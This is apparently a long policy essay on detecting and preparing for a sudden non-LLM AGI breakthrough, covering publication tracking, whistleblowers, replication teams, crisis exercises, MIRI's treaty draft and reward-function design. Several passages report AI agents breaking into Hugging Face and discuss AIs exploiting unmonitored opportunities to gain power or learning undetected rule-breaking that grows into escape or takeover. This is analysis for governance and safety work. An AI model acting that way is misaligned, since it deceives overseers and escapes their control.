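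Flyorov's inference worked because the field was small and its members had published constantly. The leading AI companies have published much less since 2023, so one more missing paper hardly stands out. Teams can also go a year without publishing by chance. If a team publishes an average of two papers a year at random times, the probability that it publishes none in a given year is *e*^−2, or about 14%. An analyst who followed 300 such teams would see about 40 of them publish nothing each year. It would be much more informative if several well-known researchers stopped publishing on one topic within a few months, especially if they had all joined the same employer.

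The closest thing to a programme for spotting such signs is a CSET project described in *China's Advanced AI Research*. The project built a pilot database of the people, institutions and research behind China's work on advanced AI, and a prototype "indications and warning watchboard" to help analysts notice and perhaps forecast developments. A follow-up, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, searched published papers and found a significant body of work on technologies that could lead to AGI, most heavily concentrated around Beijing. CSET's *Peer Watch* lists a December 2025 report on another Chinese route to AGI, "embodied AI", in which systems learn through robots and drones.

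These projects have a great advantage over a FLOP count because they look for routes to general AI other than LLMs. But they rely on open sources, so they work best on groups that don't conceal their work. An analyst could use them to learn who was working on a topic, and might then notice when those people stopped publishing. CSET's analysts look at China, but the same method would work equally well on American start-ups and European universities.

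Tracking researchers may be easier than tracking papers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from MIRI, estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The draft would have governments identify fields close to the research it would forbid and build relationships with the people who work in them.

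Tracking the few hundred people who matter most to LLMs would probably miss whoever finds a brain-like algorithm, since that person might work in computational neuroscience. That field is small enough to track too, but governments would be watching scientists who had done nothing wrong, and some of those scientists would respond by publishing less. Secrecy is uninformative when a company adopts it from the start. Sutskever's SSI has said it won't discuss its ideas, and outsiders can't infer from this whether the ideas work.

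### Reports to a government

A government could require developers to report large efficiency gains in confidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that LLMs mostly drafted and researchers checked, makes the related proposal that leading laboratories use a standard measure of the portion of their research that AI has automated. They would share the results through voluntary commitments or agreements that a government helps to arrange. Each company has reasons not to go first, because its rivals and regulators might use the figures against it. The report adds that outsiders' estimates from indirect signals would be far less reliable.

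Their proposal covers the automation of research, and a duty to report new methods would go further. None of the laws in the EU, California or New York requires developers to report efficiency gains when they find them. The first problem would be setting the threshold for reporting. Josephson notes that Amodei has said every leading company regularly finds gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes about twofold and occasionally about tenfold. A threshold of 1.2 would bring the agency more reports than it could handle. A threshold of ten would have missed the Transformer in a test at 10¹⁵ FLOP, where its gain was only sixfold.

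The agency could also use the slope, for example by asking for a report on any method whose gain is at least threefold or grows by half or more with each tenfold increase in compute. The Transformer would have met both conditions, since its gain roughly doubled with each tenfold increase.

A company could avoid reporting a gain in efficiency by choosing a comparison that makes it look small. The same new model may be ten times as efficient as the company's public system but only twice as efficient as last month's internal one. The rule would therefore have to name a fixed reference method, and the agency would need to check how it was tuned. The rule would also have to specify who must report. Limiting the duty to the largest companies would fit the expectation that they will make the breakthrough first, but it would miss one made by a start-up or a university group. A duty on everyone would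 be almost impossible to enforce, and most people who had found something important might not know it.

### People inside the laboratories

Insiders can see a discovery before anyone reports or publishes it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective ways to check compliance. Such programmes have long precedents and can test many kinds of claim. MIRI's draft would add asylum and payments for people who come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds sting operations and automated reviews of a laboratory's code.

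All of these proposals assume that inspectors know what the forbidden research looks like. A program can search code for a known technique much more easily than for an idea nobody has described. Similarly, an employee who has read a list of banned methods is more likely to notice those methods than a new one. A whistleblower also has to recognise that a result is important, and in Byrnes's scenario nearly everyone thinks the new approach is a toy until the last year or two.

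The number of insiders matters as well. Suppose that each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of speaking up in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

1 − 0.99^*n*

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is over 99% for a company project known to 500 people and about 10% for a project known to ten. Whistleblowers are therefore a reasonable safeguard against secrecy at a large company but a poor one against a small team, even if the team's members are just as willing to talk.

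Whistleblower law may not help reveal a breakthrough in time. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report that a developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but an employee who has seen a promising result on a small problem would struggle to show such a danger. The dismissals at OpenAI may also discourage others from speaking up.

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory don't risk their careers in the same way, but much of their work so far has examined events that were already known. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's August 2026 report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). Six days may be enough to reconstruct an incident from records, but nobody would know to request the records of an unpublicized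 research project that had caused no trouble.

METR's later arrangement with Anthropic is more promising because access like an employee's can last. The arrangement excludes model architectures, but evaluators might still notice a new one indirectly. Barnett points out that researchers must run experiments to develop and validate a new method. Those experiments use the company's chips. An evaluator might see that a small project had suddenly received ten times as many chips, that senior staff had moved to it, or that an internal model scored far above others trained with similar compute.

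Evaluators could also ask a company for numbers without asking it to explain its method. Every three months, for example, the company could report the largest gain it had measured and the sizes of the runs in which it had measured it. The company could lie, so evaluators would have to be able to talk privately to the staff who ran the tests. None of this would help with a company that had not let evaluators in, and a group that needed only a few hundred chips might never have considered letting them in.

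### Teams that repeat the experiments

A government could easily afford to fund an independent team that tests new designs as researchers publish them. The team would train each design at several small sizes alongside a well-tuned standard model, then measure the gain and how it changes with size. If each test cost as much as the final experiments in Gundlach's study, 1,000 tests would cost about $1.4 million in computing and use 66 GPUs for a year. If each test also took one week of an engineer's time, the team would need about 20 engineers.

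Parts of such a programme already exist, though nobody designed them for the purpose. In the NanoGPT speed competition, contestants try to train a small LLM to a fixed accuracy in the shortest time. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a post by Gundlach, uses the competition's record to estimate that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. A sudden jump in the record would stand out against this slow trend.

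People following the contest could see one useful idea about nine months before it was used in a leading open-weight model. In October 2024 Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, set a record with Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's numbers during training. In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot reported that Muon roughly halved the computing needed to train larger models, and by that July it had used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2.

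A text-prediction contest finds better ways to build LLMs, so a team looking for a new paradigm would need tests that don't assume a particular one. It would also need to spend time on designs that their inventors had shown working only on toy problems, and decide how much to improve an unfinished idea before giving up on it. Copying the published code would take a week, but making an incomplete method work could take years, and the team would then be inventing the new paradigm itself.

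Current proposals for monitoring pay little attention to research outside LLMs. Sarma and colleagues rightly want systems that can "detect discontinuities rather than just extrapolate trends", but the indicators they suggest mostly track LLMs: time horizons, scores on private benchmarks and researchers' opinions of how much AI helps them. They also group people who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits with those who expect AGI in the 2050s or later, and associate that view with avoiding the downsides of too much preparation. Byrnes thinks LLMs will fall short but still guesses 5 to 25 years, so a planner using these categories could easily assume he has nothing urgent to warn about.

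### About twenty false alarms for each real one

Real breakthroughs are so rare that even a good test would mostly flag ordinary results. Suppose that researchers claim 1,000 important new methods and one of them is a real breakthrough. A test catches 95% of real breakthroughs and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

real breakthroughs flagged: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

ordinary methods flagged: 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20

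There would be about 20 false alarms for each true alarm, so a flagged method would have less than a 5% chance of being real. If only one claim in 10,000 were real, there would be about 200 false alarms for each true one.

A second test could remove most of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would pass the real breakthrough 95% of the time and leave an average of 0.4 false alarms. A method that passed both tests would have about a 70% chance of being a real breakthrough. Money isn't the obstacle, because repeating the 21 flagged tests with a hundred times the compute would cost about $3 million.

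Independent confirmation of a new method is harder to get. If the first team tuned the standard model badly, a second team that copied its settings would repeat the mistake at larger scale. The second team should tune the standard model itself and preferably include people who expect the new method to fail.

The 95% detection rate is also optimistic for the case that matters most here. If the parts of a brain-like system do almost nothing until they are all in place, the test might catch only a fifth of real breakthroughs and would produce about 100 false alarms for each one it caught. A looser test would catch more breakthroughs but produce even more false alarms. That is worthwhile as long as a flag leads only to another experiment, but if a government announced every flag, people would soon stop paying attention.

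### Whether watching spreads the idea

Monitoring could spread the idea to more people. An important paper is hard to find among thousands, and a government team that publicly identified it would save everyone else the search. OpenAI's rivals matched o1 within months once they knew that its general approach worked. If a trusted public team confirmed that the method in an obscure paper worked, others could reproduce it just as quickly, and they would already have the published method.

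The team could reduce this risk by testing papers in large batches, including some chosen at random, so that its interest in a paper would reveal little. It could publish its testing methods and share the results only with a small group of officials. Researchers would notice if it suddenly ordered a much larger test, but they wouldn't necessarily know what it was testing.

An unpublished method could be stolen if companies described it to an agency. Descriptions of every company's best ideas would be more valuable together than any one company's ideas, and hackers have already gained access to OpenAI's internal messages. The agency could ask only for measurements, but then it would have to trust those measurements.

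Scher and Thiergart discuss two techniques that might remove the need for trust. In the first, inspectors re-run part of a company's training in a data centre that both sides believe is secure. In the second, called a zero-knowledge check, a company proves that a claim is true without revealing anything else. They propose these techniques for confirming that nobody has exceeded a limit on compute, but a company could in principle use them to show that a method reached a certain accuracy with a certain number of FLOP. Neither technique is ready, and Scher and Thiergart say most of the approaches they examined needed years of further research. They call a data centre that everyone trusts "a tall order".

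Officials who must keep a breakthrough secret will also find it hard to persuade a legislature or another government, so the argument between *t*₂ and *t*₃ may take longer. They could instead release the size of the gain and how they measured it. Rivals would then learn that something had worked, but this would help them find it much less than the name of a paper would.

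## Preparing governments and companies for short notice

People who watch for a breakthrough might miss it, or recognise it with only months to spare. Some preparations would still help, because governments and companies can finish them before anyone knows what the missing idea is. The notice a measure needs depends on *L*, the time it takes to set up, and *P*, the part of that time people have already put in:

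notice needed = *L* − *P*

A law that takes two years to pass and bring into force needs two years' notice if nobody has started on it, but only six months' if officials have already done eighteen months of the work. Once the work done in advance (*P*) equals the total time required (*L*), the measure needs no notice. A measure that is ready in time can still fail if it can't reach a small group with a cheap system.

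### Planning for more than one route

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect LLMs to develop smoothly into superintelligence. RAND questioned that expectation in *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). According to *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), a summary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, RAND's researchers pointed out that LLMs give wrong answers confidently and make mistakes when someone rewords a simple problem. Good training text is also finite, and energy costs keep growing. RAND recommended that the United States support other methods alongside LLMs, including neural networks with physics built in and computing inspired by the brain.

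Some of these doubts are weaker since experimental LLMs reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. But the advice doesn't depend on the doubts, because a government that gives LLMs a 70% chance of reaching AGI still needs to plan for the 30% chance that they won't.

But RAND was advising on a race with China, and money for other methods would probably help someone find the missing idea sooner. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* reports that China invests in LLMs and in more brain-inspired routes, and it similarly urges the American government to fund alternative approaches to general AI and examine China's research more closely. Closer scrutiny would give more notice, but the extra funding could reduce it. Byrnes considers inventing the next paradigm "part of the problem". A government can take other routes seriously without funding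 them, by employing a few specialists to follow them and writing emergency plans that don't assume general AI will be an LLM.

### Rehearsing the crisis

RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations, in which officials, company leaders and academics respond to an invented crisis caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one simulation. A simulated national security adviser led the discussion, and the players had to recommend a course of action to the president.

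The crisis began when American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then asked for direct government support, because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

The players had to judge whether to believe both claims. Many wanted to help American companies with investment, looser energy rules and access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who worried most about falling behind recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach it would gain a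 lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

Six runs of a game are thin evidence of what a president would do. They do show how much of a crisis people can spend on questions they could have discussed beforehand, such as what counts as AGI and who can check a company's claim. In the earlier example (six years from discovery to danger, two of them hidden), cutting the argument from three years to one would raise usable notice from one year to three:

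6 − 2 − 1 = 3

Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an AGI would bring a lasting advantage. A small technical team with permission to test companies' claims would be a cheap start. The team would be useful whether a claim concerned an LLM or another kind of system.

The scenario fits the view that the owners of the most computing power will build general AI first. At $2.40 a GPU-hour, $200,000 would rent the computing needed for one human lifetime of learning, and $200 billion would rent a million times as much. An intelligence agency is unlikely to find a $200,000 project the way it finds a national programme. RAND could test the case of a small project with a scenario in which the only evidence is an obscure paper and half of the president's advisers call the result a toy.

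Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, see a similar problem with planning in stages. They divide US-China competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it (CNAS, 2026). They add that the phases could blur if AGI's arrival is neither discrete nor observable. An emergency plan that takes effect when a rival is "on the cusp" might then never be triggered.

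RAND's other scenarios are more useful for preparing for short notice because they start from the damage. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and specialists, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. Doctors would have to contain the pandemic whatever kind of AI had designed the virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which the players acted as the senior committee of the National Security Council. Rich Girven of RAND calls preparedness a discipline that people must practise before they need it.

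### Riding it out

A government could also prepare its country to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it and however it works. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose this for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They fear that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country to build AGI will permanently dominate the others, could end in war. Under their strategy, the United States would neither try to win that race nor limit the pace of research.

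Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War. Missile submarines, for example, could survive a surprise attack and strike back, which gave each side less reason to attack first. Frelinger and Mueller similarly propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) makes a related case, treating resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive AI strategy.

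This approach suits an uncertain future because it needs no forecast of AGI's date, design or hardware. Byrnes doubts that it could cope with a superintelligence because of what he calls "free energy", the unexploited opportunities an AI could use to gain power. Examples are profitable businesses that nobody has started, chips that nobody has hacked or secured, and people whom nobody has manipulated or taught to resist manipulation. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI systems could use up these opportunities before a dangerous system arrived. Byrnes replies that more capable systems can find more opportunities, so even if mediocre AGIs had spread around the world for five years and taken every one they could see, a superintelligence would find many more.

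MIRI's researchers add that it may one day be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but an AI that can attack them could exist before anyone has finished doing so. They also think a superintelligence could invent kinds of attack that nobody had prepared for.

These are good reasons not to rely on resilience against a superintelligence, but they are weaker objections to using it against a criminal with a stolen model, a hostile state or an early, clumsy version of the new paradigm. Resilience is therefore most useful if Greenblatt is right that the first versions would be weak, and least useful if Byrnes is right that almost nothing separates them from superintelligence.

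### A worldwide limit on training

MIRI would rather prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its draft treaty of November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would have been over the limit. The ban could last for decades.

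Inspectors would enforce the ban mainly by tracking chips. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, would have to put it in a monitored facility. Governments would search for undeclared clusters through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections. The drafters think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. New chips are easier to track because one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors.

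Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a group that kept to that many chips could hardly train a banned model by accident or in secret. The drafters expect this protection to erode because they assume that the computing needed to train a given model falls to a third each year. To keep the same control, inspectors would have to track clusters a third of the size each year, and after about two and a half years one chip would do the work of 16. Eventually home computers could train dangerous models, and the drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those computers or should try.

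They also fear sudden improvements. They credit the Transformer with a 7.2-fold reduction in computing, about two years of progress at once, and point out that a similar idea might come with little warning. A different paradigm would probably need far less computing, and they admit that the treaty "would not be robust" to a successful one.

For these reasons the treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training methods, ways to train a model across scattered sites, and better AI chips. It could later cover brain-inspired AI. Developers could still build systems for particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors would allow only approved methods and would treat an unfamiliar algorithm as evidence of forbidden research. This rule is one of the few in any current proposal that could detect a new paradigm during its development, though only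 in a declared run.

Forethought replied in 2026 that the case for restricting research is weaker than the drafters thought. If most past progress came from scale-dependent algorithms, a cap on the size of training runs would also have prevented much of the algorithmic progress. The next table applies the drafters' reasoning to different rates of progress. The lower two use the earlier estimate of progress at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, with and without the Transformer's share.

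| Assumed yearly fall in the computing needed | Time until one chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|
| 3-fold (MIRI's assumption) | 2.5 years |
| 1.9-fold (progress at fixed computing) | 4.3 years |
| 1.12-fold (the same, without the Transformer) | About 24 years |

The last figure is probably too reassuring. It counts only improvements in predicting text, and Forethought concedes that the evidence about later training stages is inconclusive. It also comes from runs a million times smaller than the cap, where some useful ideas wouldn't yet have shown a benefit. Still, if the true figure is close to it, governments would have time to adjust the cap gradually.

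Forethought is more sceptical of plans that restrict research while computing grows. One example is AI 2040, a proposal to let the largest training runs expand from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing work on algorithms. Larger tests make a good idea's advantage more obvious, so researchers would find it hard not to discover one. If governments can enforce only one kind of limit, this favours limiting computing.

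Forethought's reply answers MIRI's worry about steady erosion but not its worry about a new paradigm. On the drafters' own assumptions, 16 H100s would take about 21 hours to complete the 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP run that Byrnes expects, and a run that size would need no approval. A run matching a whole human lifetime of computation, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would need approval, but a group could finish it in seven months on a cluster small enough to hide. Only the limits on research would apply to the smaller run, and MIRI concedes in its draft that work on alternative paradigms might involve just a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

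### Why Byrnes expects regulation to miss

Byrnes thinks neither limit would reach the people who try out toy models and post their results. He thinks it would be only marginally helpful for governments to know where every giant data centre is and what it is running. He expects a typical training run to use something like ten H100s, which he considers "all-but-impossible to track or govern".

He also worries that campaigns against LLMs could help the researchers he fears most. Someone building a replacement for LLMs can tell campaigners that they are on the same side. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says nearly everyone he can think of in this line of work already describes it in safety terms such as "controllability" and "robustness". He thinks they are sincere but mistaken, and that regulators will believe them.

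MIRI and Byrnes cite American export controls on encryption software but draw opposite lessons. MIRI's draft lists the controls as a precedent for restricting research, since they limited the private use of encryption until 1996. Byrnes says that they failed to stop encryption from spreading and that the courts found them unconstitutional. The legal history is less clear than he implies. A federal appeals panel ruled against the controls in 1999, but the court later withdrew that ruling, and the government loosened the rules before a final decision.

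A ban could gain time even if some researchers ignored it. The drafters point out that most researchers want legal, paid work. If a ban drove away four-fifths of the people looking for a new paradigm, and the rate of discovery were proportional to the number of people looking, an expected wait of five years would become 25. The real delay would be shorter, because the most determined researchers would carry on, but it could still last years. Byrnes's better objection is political. He finds it hard to imagine a government treating papers about toy models as it treats nuclear secrets.

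Rival governments would also have to trust each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other even though both would gain from cooperating. An invented set of payoffs shows the problem:

| What a country does | If the other cooperates | If the other sabotages |
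|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Sabotages | 4 | 1 |

Sabotage earns a country one point more than cooperation whatever the other side does, so both choose it and get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Root finds that repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and the prospect of decisive new weapons all make the rivalry worse. Shared dangers, such as misuse or an AI that escapes control, could make cooperation possible. Suppose that each country that chooses sabotage also speeds up a dangerous race, and that this takes *c* points from *both* countries. Against a cooperative rival, a country gets 3 from cooperating and 4 − *c* from sabotage. Against a saboteur, it gets −*c* from cooperating and 1 − 2*c* from sabotage. Cooperation is better in both cases if *c* is greater than 1.

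Leaders would have to believe in that cost before they acted on it. If AGI arrives with little warning, most of the evidence for it will come too late for negotiations. The drafters accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't yet exist, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence and transparency. These would raise *P* for the treaty.

### How much notice each measure needs

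The times in the next table are rough judgements, except where the paragraphs below give a source. They assume the government or company is trying hard.

| Measure | Notice needed from a standing start | Notice needed once prepared | If a small group has the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening computer networks | Years | None | Helps against weak systems and misuse, little against superintelligence |
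| Biosecurity: screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for new diseases | Years | None for screening, days or weeks for stockpiles | The same |
| Emergency powers and a list of contacts | Months to two years | Hours to days | Useful only if officials can identify the group |
| Compulsory incident reporting | One to two years | Days | Most current laws wouldn't cover the group |
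| Leading developer spends its lead on testing | Months, if it has no tests ready | None, but the lead itself sets the limit | Works only if that group has a lead and uses it |
| Moratorium on large training runs | Years | Weeks for the largest sites, longer for the rest | Misses any run below the cap |

If general AI arrives with no notice, only preparations already in place will help. Hospitals with tested backups can treat patients during a cyberattack, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to supply part of a dangerous virus without knowing who designed it. These measures also protect against harm from LLMs, so they are easy to justify now.

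Governments can prepare a list of emergency contacts at very little cost. Officials need to know whom to call at each AI company, cloud provider and allied government, and which scientists can judge an unfamiliar learning algorithm within a day. Emergency powers are harder to prepare. The players in RAND's exercise who wanted to bypass normal procedures were improvising, but a legislature could decide in advance which steps officials may skip, for how long and who must review the decision. Without a time limit, a government could keep these powers after a false alarm, when it had no reason to.

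Laws can make developers report incidents quickly. California gives covered developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and New York's law allows 72 hours. But these deadlines apply only to developers the laws cover, and only when something goes wrong, so they would not require a company to report a training run that succeeded without incident.

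A leading developer can slow down only while its lead lasts. MIRI estimates in its draft that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Byrnes also estimated a lead of months at best for a team with a new paradigm. A company that had to design its safety tests during those months would lose most of that time. It could write the tests now, along with rules for who can order a pause and what test result would end it.

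Governments could help by announcing that companies may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, as Byrnes suggests. Two companies whose progress is a month apart could then agree to stop at the same time, which neither could safely do alone. Byrnes also thinks changes to liability law might help slightly. Governments could take either step without a forecast of when general AI will arrive.

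Preparation would make the most difference to a moratorium. In its draft, MIRI expects that governments could locate large data centres in days or weeks. Its outline timetable would give owners ten days to declare and centralise clusters of more than 100,000 chips, and another thirty days for clusters of more than 10,000. Only governments that had already agreed the terms, trained inspectors and chosen the monitored sites could meet this timetable.

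Waiting also makes a moratorium harder to enforce. Once somebody has trained a dangerous system, inspectors have to control what existing models do as well as what developers train. The drafters say it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research.

### What preparation costs

Limits on research do the widest harm. The treaty would forbid people to fund, teach, supervise or publish prohibited work, and its drafters call restricting research "normally a bad idea". If the list came to include brain-inspired AI, neuroscientists who study how the cortex learns, many of whom work on disease, would need a ruling on whether their next paper was legal. Others might stop publishing to be safe, and anyone watching the literature for a breakthrough would then see less of the research.

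Enforcement would be hardest against very small groups, where it would matter most. Inspectors could interview staff at large companies and place auditors there, but two researchers with a few gaming graphics cards could work for years without attracting attention. The drafters also accept that a government could misuse chip tracking and the monitoring of scientists to suppress its opponents. They think a race to superintelligence would carry a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the technology. That comparison depends on their forecast that superintelligence is the alternative. If AGI turns out to be decades away, people would live with the monitoring for decades and gain much less from it.

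Preparation for an unlikely case also takes money from likelier ones. Suppose that $10 million spent on hospital networks would prevent $30 million of damage however AI develops. The same money spent on specialists in non-LLM methods would prevent $150 million, but only if a small group finds the missing idea. The specialists are the better purchase only if the chance of that is higher than

30 ÷ 150 = 20%

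Real figures would be far less certain, and the returns would change as spending grew. The first five specialists in a neglected field might accomplish more than another five in a crowded one, or they might accomplish almost nothing if the field is neglected because nobody can yet say what a government should do about it. A ministry could find out by hiring a few specialists and running one exercise about a cheap system from an unknown group, before asking a legislature to fund anything larger.

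## Choosing alignment research before the design is known

Alignment research is harder to do in advance than emergency planning, which governments can do without knowing what kind of AI will cause the emergency. To make a system care about people, a researcher has to know something about how it comes to want anything, and nobody can study a design that doesn't exist yet. Most of the field has responded by studying LLMs. If AGI needs a different way of learning, some of that work will be useless, and researchers can't yet be sure which part.

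Work on one kind of AI sometimes helps with another. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught programs to play video games, and a simulated robot to do a backflip, by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. Developers later used the same method to turn LLMs into helpful assistants, although the 2017 programs didn't use language. Other findings are specific to one design. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about LLMs, discusses "shallow safety alignment", in which safety training mostly changes the first few words of a model's reply. Fixing this would make LLMs safer but would do little for a system that doesn't produce its behaviour word by word.

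### Starting with the methods people already have

In November 2016, before LLMs existed, Christiano argued for alignment research on known methods. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean a system that matches people without any new idea about how intelligence works, and alignment research aimed at such systems became known as prosaic alignment. He put the chance that someone would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%, which he thought was enough to make it the field's largest focus.

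His main reason was that the work could begin at once. Researchers could already write down code that might reach AGI with enough computing power, so they might already know what problem they would face. He didn't think having the finished system would make the problem much clearer. If they could do nothing useful in 2016, they would probably be just as stuck when AGI arrived.

Christiano also calculated how much it costs researchers not to know the details of the design. Suppose that each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, and that the likeliest design has probability *p*. If researchers put all their effort into that design, a fraction *p* of their work will be useful on average. Knowing the design in advance could therefore make them at most 1/*p* times as productive:

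1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times, if the likeliest design has a 40% chance

He was thinking of choices among a few known methods. The formula is much less comforting when the design depends on an idea nobody has had, because researchers can bet only on designs they can describe. The average also hides the other 60% of cases, in which these researchers would have nothing to use.

Christiano's remaining reasons still apply if AGI needs a new idea. He expected any AGI to use many of the same techniques as a prosaic one and so share many of its problems. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later, and AI that arrives early is more likely to use known methods. Some researchers at MIRI thought nobody could align a prosaic AGI. Christiano replied that if they were right, people needed to find out early, because governments would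 then have to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe.

Known methods have since gone further than most people expected in 2016, which supports his choice. But the system he described wasn't much like a chatbot. He thought developers would most likely train it by reinforcement learning, and he worried that nobody knew how to turn human wishes into a reward. Byrnes now works on a similar problem.

### Why good behaviour might not carry over

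Byrnes agrees that today's LLMs are mostly nice, and he finds it implausible that the niceness hides a plot. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he attributes it to the way they get their abilities. He gives a partly invented example of a model's chance of writing a difficult proof correctly:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Predicting text | 0.1% |
| Feedback on its answers | 1% |
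| Trial and error on problems with checkable answers | 30% |

He concludes that about 99% of an LLM's competence comes from imitation, but by his own numbers the share is nearer 95%, since text prediction accounts for 47 of the 49.5 tenfold improvements. Either way, the model learns the ordinary decency of many of the people it imitates along with their skills, and later training mostly selects among habits it already has.

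A brain-like learner would not get its behaviour this way. Byrnes imagines one watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. It learns that people who queue get ice cream and that nobody minds. This gives it no reason to join the queue unless it already wants ice cream, and no reason to care about Ahmed. Byrnes thinks inborn social drives are why most people would feel something if Ahmed looked sad. He expects a system without such drives to treat people like any other complicated mechanism and to cooperate only while it benefits from doing so.

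This argument also depends on the system having long-term aims that people might get in the way of. Byrnes thinks any AI capable of ambitious projects will have such aims. He is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky because he thinks that kind of AI could also have other kinds of preferences, like wanting people to stay in control while it works. He says nobody knows how to build those preferences in.

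*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* goes further, accepting that LLMs contain no hidden schemer and taking this as evidence that they are not a complete route to AGI. The paper's position seems too strong as a guide to research, since the 2017 method became useful for a kind of AI that its inventors hadn't tested it on.

### What to put in the reward function

Byrnes bases his research programme on the expectation that a brain-like AGI will have a reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens as good or bad. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he describes it as a slot in the source code where programmers can put whatever they want. He argues that the wrong code would produce an AGI that doesn't care whether people live or die, and that no one yet knows what the right code is.

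A small change to this code can have a large effect. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, which becomes superb at winning when its reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but would become superb at losing if a programmer swapped the two numbers.

It's hard to write a good reward function because a program can punish only the misbehaviour it detects. For example, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the AI visibly does or on the state of the world, and he says almost every published reward function is of this kind. An AI that breaks a rule unnoticed keeps what it gained, so it learns that careful rule-breaking is rewarded. Byrnes expects the lesson to grow from small cheats into schemes for escape or takeover. He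 bases that prediction on reasoning about how such learners work, since nobody has a brain-like AGI to test.

Byrnes thinks people are evidence that a better kind of reward function exists. The brain's reward system, which lies mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes pain feel bad and eating when hungry feel good. He believes it also makes a friend's suffering feel bad and other people's approval feel good. It can respond to thoughts as well as events. Someone who realises an hour late that a confusing remark was a compliment feels pleased then, and someone who has seen a large spider nearby doesn't relax by closing their eyes. A programmer might imitate this by giving the reward function access to some of the AI's thoughts.

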